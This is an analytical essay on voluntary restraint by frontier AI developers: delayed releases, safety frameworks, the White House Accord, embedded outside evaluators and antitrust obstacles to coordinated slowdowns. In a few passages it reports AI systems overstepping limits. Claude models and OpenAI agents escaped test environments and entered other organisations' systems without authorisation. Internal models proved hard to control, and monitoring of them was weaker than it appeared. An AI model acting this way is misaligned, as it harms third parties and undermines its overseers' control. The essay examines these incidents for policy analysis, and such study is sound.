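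Biologists provide a clearer example. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause gave people time to write safety rules, which replaced most of it the next year at a conference at Asilomar in California. Scientists were also the most determined to end the pause, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note. They think this kind of self-government works best when the military and commercial stakes are modest, and expect it to be too weak to govern a technology that could transform the balance of power or make one firm very rich.

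Restraint was easier in the past when a technology took many years to develop and earned nothing along the way, because stopping early sacrificed little. It was also easier when one institution controlled the work and could end it with a single decision. Public revulsion sometimes helped too. These conditions are mostly absent in AI. Each new model earns money before the next one is ready, and several companies in at least two countries could carry on if one stopped.

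The purely voluntary measures in the nuclear record were the quick ones, which suits a fast takeoff well. The NPT came into force almost 25 years after the first bomb, whereas Breit's censorship took a few weeks to set up and Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days. Earlier talks had prepared the way for both voluntary measures. Breit had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and his friends, and the two presidents could draw on decades of negotiations between their governments. AI developers that wanted to slow down together in the middle of a takeoff would need to know beforehand whom to call, what to ask for and how to check the answer.

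## What have AI developers given up by choice?

AI developers have several times held a model back when no law required it. Their rivals have copied the easier kinds of restraint, such as publishing a safety policy, but have seldom copied a delay. Four tests help in judging these steps. A step that involves no sacrifice probably doesn't slow anybody down. One that a company drops under pressure won't last into a takeoff. Rivals have little reason to respond to a step that outsiders can't check, and a step that no rival follows restrains only one developer.

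| Step | Costly? | Kept? | Could outsiders check? | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds its first chatbot, 2022 | Yes, probably billions of dollars | Yes, until March 2023 | No | No |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Not very | About half, on public evidence | Partly | Yes, 16 companies signed |
| Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards lag, 2023 | Potentially very | No, dropped in February 2026 | Partly | Partly, with similar policies |
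| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, 2026 | Yes, part of its lead | Yes, until June | Mostly | Unclear |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Not very | Too early to tell | Depends on each company's auditor | Yes, six companies signed |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic, 2026 | Somewhat | Mostly | Yes | OpenAI promised to |
| Anthropic postpones a training run, 2026 | Yes, at least six weeks | So far | Hardly | Not yet |

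### A chatbot held back in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training its first Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. The company had about 50 employees, and a successful launch could have made it famous. TIME reports that Amodei chose to keep testing the model rather than release it, partly because he didn't want to start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

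The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars and delayed the race by three months at most. Anthropic did not announce it at the time, so it could not set an example for OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the delay helped. The release of ChatGPT alerted regulators to the dangers of advanced AI, and an earlier launch of Claude might have alerted them sooner. Amodei told the magazine he suspected he had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The decision had a lasting benefit for Anthropic, because many people who worried about AI took it as a sign that the company would put safety before money.

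### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. They promised, among other things, to have experts test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect model weights from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content, but none promised to delay or slow development.

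In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into specific criteria and gave credit only for conduct a company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was little more than half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

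The scores are best read as a measure of how much outsiders could confirm two years later. Outsiders could confirm least about protection against theft, the promise that matters most in a race. A company that scored zero there might still have excellent security and publish nothing about it. Parts of the scoring also suit some signatories badly, because they build mostly on other companies' models.

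### Safety frameworks and their small print

Anthropic tried a more formal kind of restraint in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stronger safeguards before continuing if a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability, such as giving someone real help making a biological weapon. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The models of 2023 needed ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need ASL-3.

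Rivals did follow this step. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and that some companies also introduced filters like its own to block help with biological weapons.

Those filters block many harmless requests in order to catch nearly every dangerous one. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic has kept the filters anyway, which is some evidence that a voluntary safeguard can survive commercial pressure.

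The companies have been less consistent on procedure. Anthropic's internal review in 2024 found small lapses, which the company lists in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic 2026). For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

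In a more serious case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next safety level, by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would never have a model at one level without knowing what the next required. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic still hadn't defined ASL-4 as promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did state which abilities would call for ASL-4. But Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to specify the tests that would warn of those abilities, and it had not done so.

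Anthropic had formally dropped the promise on March 31, about seven weeks before the release, explaining that dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels. It recorded this in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main list of changes on its website. Eight days before the release, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, but a promise to prepare in advance is worth much less if the company can withdraw it just before having to keep it.

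Other developers were cutting corners on safety at about the same time. Obsolete cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing from months to days, and notes that Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its leading model.

### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the part that came closest to capability restraint. It had committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the stricter safeguards in the second group.

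Anthropic's main reason was one sceptics often give, that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The company also found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, companies have more powerful models. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concludes that security strong enough to stop the most capable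 states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Williams and Freund add that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean a pause. The change alarmed them at first, but they came to prefer a weaker, honest policy to a strict one that Anthropic wouldn't have followed. They also note that Anthropic had widened the policy's escape clause in 2024, from extreme emergencies to any case where another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

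Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has lost any significant lead. But the American companies are only a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have such evidence. Second, it will delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it can't yet match them, so a single competitor without such measures would release it from this promise.

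The rewritten policy may already have changed what Anthropic is required to do. Mowshowitz reports that in November Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. If she is right, the old policy would have required Anthropic to introduce stronger safeguards, pause, or invoke its escape clause. The new policy requires it to pursue some published goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and to submit a risk report to outside review.

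In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It would have had that freedom without the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the February version as a plan of action and warns readers not to treat it as a set of commitments.

Yet Anthropic began holding back its first Mythos models in February 2026, the same month that it dropped the promise. It did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use for hacking. In the meantime it gave selected partners access so that they could repair their own systems. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

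Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for four months, which anyone could verify and which was a bigger sacrifice than anything in the White House commitments. The delay gave defenders time before hackers could use similar models. It did much less to slow a takeoff, because Anthropic could use Mythos in its own research throughout.

### Nine hours in September

By September 2026 the companies were under much more pressure. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned, publicly warning of the danger to humanity, and members of Congress were demanding action before the November elections. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes what followed on September 12. At 10 a.m. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right."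 Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

The developers gave up little by agreeing, because nobody had named a date or a limit. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an agreed pace among democratic governments and industry, and an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman called that step a great idea and promised OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety.

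David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the companies only wanted rules that suited them, or that the whole thing was an election stunt. His challenge was fair, since the leading companies could have announced a delay that day.

OpenAI did hold a model back 16 days later, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after that, in mid-November. The value of the delay depends on how much OpenAI fixed the problems that had worried its researchers.

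Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, saying that the company had too much safety work to do. This was probably a smaller sacrifice than it might seem, since by the end of September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The White House Accord

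On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its terms at length. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems.
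2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking followed several incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

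The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but they didn't appoint a common auditor or choose a method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor looks at. The car makers' 2016 braking promise was undemanding, but it specified a device, a test and a deadline, so outsiders could easily tell who had kept it.

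Nobody agreed to slow down, either. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent. During Altman's speech at the launch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Whatever effect the Accord has on later legislation, Meta and xAI accepted outside auditing in principle under it, as did the companies that had already promised to admit evaluators.

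### Outsiders with a badge

Companies had given outside evaluators access before September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. Amodei's promise went further, because embedded evaluators would have continuing access much like an employee's.

Anthropic put much of this into practice within five weeks. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space, and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information, or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

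These terms came from some bargaining. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

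Mowshowitz concludes that the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either Anthropic or OpenAI. For example, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks in METR's November report on the pace of the company's research. The companies also choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism.

On October 20, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim, in its August risk report, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples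 that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

This is evidence against the view that voluntary safeguards are already keeping people safe. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, each new generation will be less safe than the last unless the safeguards improve. The episode was encouraging as a test of outside review, however, because Anthropic showed unflattering evidence to a critic, who then published a negative conclusion.

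The risk report, a kind of document Anthropic introduced when it dropped its promise to pause, also contained embarrassing material. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers, among other things, a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

### Six weeks of training time

On November 30 Amodei announced Anthropic's largest voluntary steps of the autumn, which he presents in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as first moves towards the laws he wants. Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better flag misuse, and it would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The Straits Times reports that it had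 also delayed full internal use of one frontier model. That last delay bears most directly on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic to postpone the training run, and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security and safety work by January. Anthropic had meanwhile found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were making similar moves. Anthropic was also training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and replacing outside software with its own.

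Six weeks is a large part of a typical lead. The delay uses up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over the next American company if that lead is three months, and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers if that lead is six to twelve months. The true loss is somewhat smaller because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the time, but moving engineers away from capability work could slow the company long after January.

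Much of the security work protects the model, and therefore Anthropic's lead, from theft. It is weaker evidence of whether the next model will pursue the aims its developers intend. That depends on what the alignment researchers do with the extra weeks, and Anthropic has published much less about their results than about the number of security issues it fixed.

### What rivals did in the same months

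Rivals kept releasing models. Meta released Wonder in October. Google ended its Gemini 4 releases in November with Neon, which it said ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Two days after Amodei's essay, it opened its personal agents, which can browse the web and make purchases, to subscribers paying $20 a month.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the essay within hours. They proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. Such limits could eventually matter more than a six-week delay, but they don't yet require OpenAI to give anything up. Five days later, it was too early to tell whether any rival would postpone a training run of its own.

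Amodei says one company's example spreads through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits care about.

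This kind of pressure probably works better for some steps than for others. A company can publish a framework or admit six evaluators within months, giving up little, and then tell recruits about it. But it has to give up time in the race to match another company's delay. The pressure also has to overcome a company's habits. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. By then, OpenAI had published a framework and promised to admit evaluators.

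### Marketing or sacrifice?

A cynic can explain the November announcement without assuming that Anthropic cared about safety. The company had listed its shares on November 19 and had raised $81.3 billion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a technology blog, argues that outsiders never saw the original training date and won't see the new one, so they have only Anthropic's word that there was a delay. Anthropic had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in its share prospectus of October 26, and then presented it as leadership on safety. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 had come out in the ten weeks before the announcement. When Amodei published the essay, the shares rose by about 7 percent.

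Parts of this case are weaker than they look. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. It also concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise in its price hard to interpret. Even if investors did welcome the delay, and Anthropic profited from its reputation for caution, the company would still have given up those weeks of training.

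Anthropic's wider conduct supports both readings. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed things the company had done to speed up AI, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating its own research, and a team designing its own chips. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and that the company's costly safety measures far outweighed them. He cited the filters, the delay to Mythos, and Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. That refusal gave up revenue, but it also fits Anthropic's interest in staying ahead. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures were expensive, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them.

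Fear could also explain the paused releases. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies reportedly had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had trouble controlling them in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

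If those accounts are accurate, Anthropic may have given up less than it seems by pausing releases, since a model that misbehaved in public could cost it more than a few months of sales. The pause still counts as restraint, because a less careful company might have released the models anyway. But employees were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would do little to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

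For fast-takeoff risk, Anthropic's motive matters mainly as a clue to what it will do when caution stops being good for business. Some evidence will come in January, when Anthropic will have to decide whether its security is good enough to begin training. By then, Google and OpenAI will have had another month or more to catch up. METR's staff inside Anthropic could confirm when training starts and what the company had finished by then, if Anthropic lets them publish it.

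## Does voluntary restraint lead to binding rules or replace them?

The steps Anthropic took in November gained a few weeks at one company. They will have achieved much more if they help Congress to require similar steps of every developer, but they could do harm if Congress concludes from them that it needn't act.

### From company policy to law

California has already turned one voluntary practice, publishing a safety framework, into a legal requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first such framework. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn the authorities. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

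This was easier because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written frameworks, so nobody could plausibly say that writing one was impractical. Federal regulators had similarly relied on the car industry's own specifications after the 1966 safety act.

Amodei argued for such laws in June 2025. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wanted a national standard that would make developers disclose how they test for serious risks. The leading companies were already doing this voluntarily, but he argued that their reasons might change as models became more powerful. This partly answers the sceptics' fear that companies will abandon restraint as they near a decisive lead, because a law would hold them to a practice they adopted when it was easy, even after it became a burden.

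But a law of this kind can be as weak as the practice it copies. Under SB 53, each company still writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version with an explanation. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it has one document to satisfy the law and another that sets out its actual policy. A company that can be fined for breaking the promises in its compliance framework has a reason to promise less there.

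The law also exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. Lawmakers use such thresholds to spare small companies, though Lawfare reports that startups dispute that they escape the burden. The exemption leaves a gap in addressing takeoff risk, since a small company with a much better training method might start a takeoff.

Amodei's five principles for a federal law go much further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out, and each has some voluntary precedent.

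| Principle | What companies already do | What the law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Publish risk reports | Assessments when training or internal use begins; disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Test models and invite outside testers | Government-approved testers; power to block release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Admit evaluators of their choice | Access that a company could not withdraw |
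| Waiting period | Anthropic is trying 14 days | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Standards that rise with ability | Anthropic postponed a training run | Power to stop models that fall short |

Mowshowitz supports the first principle but doubts that it would constrain a company determined to evade it. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. A waiting period is easier to enforce because it is a set number of days. Anthropic's trial could show lawmakers which models should trigger the waiting period and how often people apply the exemption for safety research too broadly.

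Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. This would keep open the route that SB 53 took. In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would probably have blocked SB 53 without replacing it.

### The Race to the Top

Voluntary steps can also spread without a law. Anthropic hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practice. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. They face pressure to do so because recruits, and sometimes customers, prefer a responsible company, and because published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. Amodei stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

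But he admits to "a real tension". A company at the front has more power to improve its rivals' practices, but it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards good practice. He thinks this trade-off is a bad one because even the best current practice is, in his view, still woefully inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could improve its rivals' practices from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent.

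Whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk depends partly on how much it speeds up AI development. Suppose it brings superintelligence forward by six months, and that safety work needs between 0 and 10 more years, with every length equally likely. Losing six months would then lower the chance of survival by 5 percentage points, and the practices that rivals copy from Anthropic would have to raise it by more than that. Nobody has measured either effect. Filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons may be well worth copying, but they would do little about a misaligned AI in a fast takeoff.

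Voluntary restraint may do more good by changing which companies want a law. A developer whose filters drive customers to more permissive rivals would gain if those rivals had to install filters too. Each costly step therefore gives the company that took it a commercial reason to support a rule for everyone, and it is easier for legislators to regulate a divided industry than a united one.

### Washington and Beijing

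Agreement between states is the slowest route, but the only one that could bind Chinese developers. September's calls for a slowdown made a poor start toward such an agreement. Amodei's first essay proposed cooperating with China on safety, but also asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" two days later. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power.

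Nevertheless, within two weeks Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a dialogue on AI for November. The American and Soviet governments had similarly agreed to a hotline about six weeks before signing the 1963 test ban. But Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), so neither side was offering to slow down.

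Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to do this. Voluntary steps in the United States could help most directly with setting that threshold, because companies that disclose their incidents now give officials real cases to base it on.

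The claim that voluntary restraint produced the channel is harder to support. The July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, is a more obvious cause. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. On November 16 the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Three days later, at a meeting in Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the meeting that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

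Chinese officials have some reason to distrust a slowdown that comes with export controls, because it would preserve an American lead. A real delay by an American company is better evidence of good faith than an essay, because it gives up part of that lead. China has not made a comparable gesture yet.

### When companies act to forestall a law

Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid regulation. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, polluting firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers who want a law against pollution then decide whether to campaign for one, which takes time and money.

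Suppose a law would be worth 10 units to the consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4, for a net gain of 6. If the firms voluntarily clean up by an amount worth 6, the consumers would gain nothing more by campaigning. The firms avoid the stricter law, and the consumers are no worse off than if they had campaigned and won, because saving the cost of the campaign makes up for the dirtier air. If the firms offer only 3, the consumers campaign anyway. If campaigning would cost 12, the consumers never start, and the firms needn't offer anything.

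So firms do more voluntarily when the threat of a law is credible. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in American data, in which toxic releases fell more where conservation groups had more members.

The consumers avoid ending up worse off only if they know what the voluntary measures are worth and the firms can't withdraw them. If consumers believe that measures worth 2 are worth 6, they give up a campaign that would have brought them 6 and get 2 instead. If the firms drop the measures after political pressure has faded, the consumers get nothing unless they campaign again.

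AI companies fit these conditions poorly. Outsiders cannot easily judge a company's security or its alignment work, and a company can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic has done. In a fast takeoff, the public would have no time to start another campaign. People in other countries would also bear the risk, and they can't lobby Congress effectively however much they spend.

The US government's preference for self-policing makes matters worse. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring safety tests, which left the companies largely to police themselves. After the September statements, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A hostile president makes a law harder to pass,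 so in the model companies can forestall one by offering very little. The White House Accord, in which nobody promised to slow down, looks much like such an offer.

Anthropic's behaviour fits the theory less well, because a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for regulators with the power to stop its training runs. A cynic could reply that the request carries little risk while the president opposes it. The model would also predict the timing of Anthropic's largest steps, four weeks after Republican losses in the midterm elections, if those losses made a law more likely. But the company had other reasons to act that month, including the state of its security. Voluntary offers also don't always prevent a law. The car makers proposed to police themselves in 1966, and Congress regulated them that year.

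### Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He explains that neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. An agreement could provide that assurance, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

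On September 18, 2026, six days after the chief executives' statements, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, making their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, but object that the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They trace the coordination to a joint statement in July about the pressure on companies not to slow down alone.

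The suit may well fail, since the executives publicly endorsed an essay without agreeing on any date or limit. A real agreement would face more legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover it. A safety motive might not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

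Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Antitrust officials were unenthusiastic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the big companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited the companies to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

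Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The car makers' alleged pact on exhaust controls is an example. Another expert preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to amend or withdraw.

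The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different kinds of cooperation in mind. In 2014 the government said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and similar guidance could cover warnings about dangerous model behaviour. A slowdown requires competitors to coordinate their pace of development or the timing of releases, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 precedent does not necessarily settle whether they may do so.

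A company can slow down by itself, and American law generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation. A company takes a much greater antitrust risk if it promises a competitor that it will slow down if the competitor does too. In the race models, this kind of conditional restraint works better than one company slowing down alone. Antitrust law therefore pushes companies either to take the piecemeal steps that achieve least or to ask for a binding law.

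### How governments could lose the option

A government that decides to restrain AI in 2030 may no longer be able to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how this might happen. Barnett, who works at MIRI, assumes that governments would limit the computing power used for training, because training models is much easier to control than running them. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

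Chips might spread so widely that governments could not find them all. Better training methods might let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer chips, or with small groups of chips spread across many places. Companies might train a dangerous model before any limit existed. Restraint might also become politically impossible because the economy depended on AI, the companies had grown too powerful, or the United States and China were at war.

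Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and a rule exempts groups of 16 chips or fewer, a developer could train an equally capable model within that limit after about eight years at the slow rate, or just over two at the fast rate.

Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others. A government can rein in a company's political influence or change its mind about inspections, but it can't make researchers forget a better training method. It also can't prove to a rival that it has deleted a model, because normal training leaves many copies and even the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett also sees no clear sign that would warn governments before they passed a point of no return, and so advises them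 to act early.

The recommendations are for governments, but companies could carry out some of them voluntarily. They could stop publishing methods for training across scattered chips, and keep the weights of their strongest models secret and well guarded. They could tell governments what their models can do and how many chips they own, and test monitoring equipment in their own data centres. Delaying the training of any model that could automate AI research would be most valuable, since Barnett thinks such a model would make later restraint far harder.

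By this standard, keeping Mythos off general sale did little, because the model already existed. Postponing a training run is better, but a six-week delay at one company does not slow the spread of chips or research at other companies.

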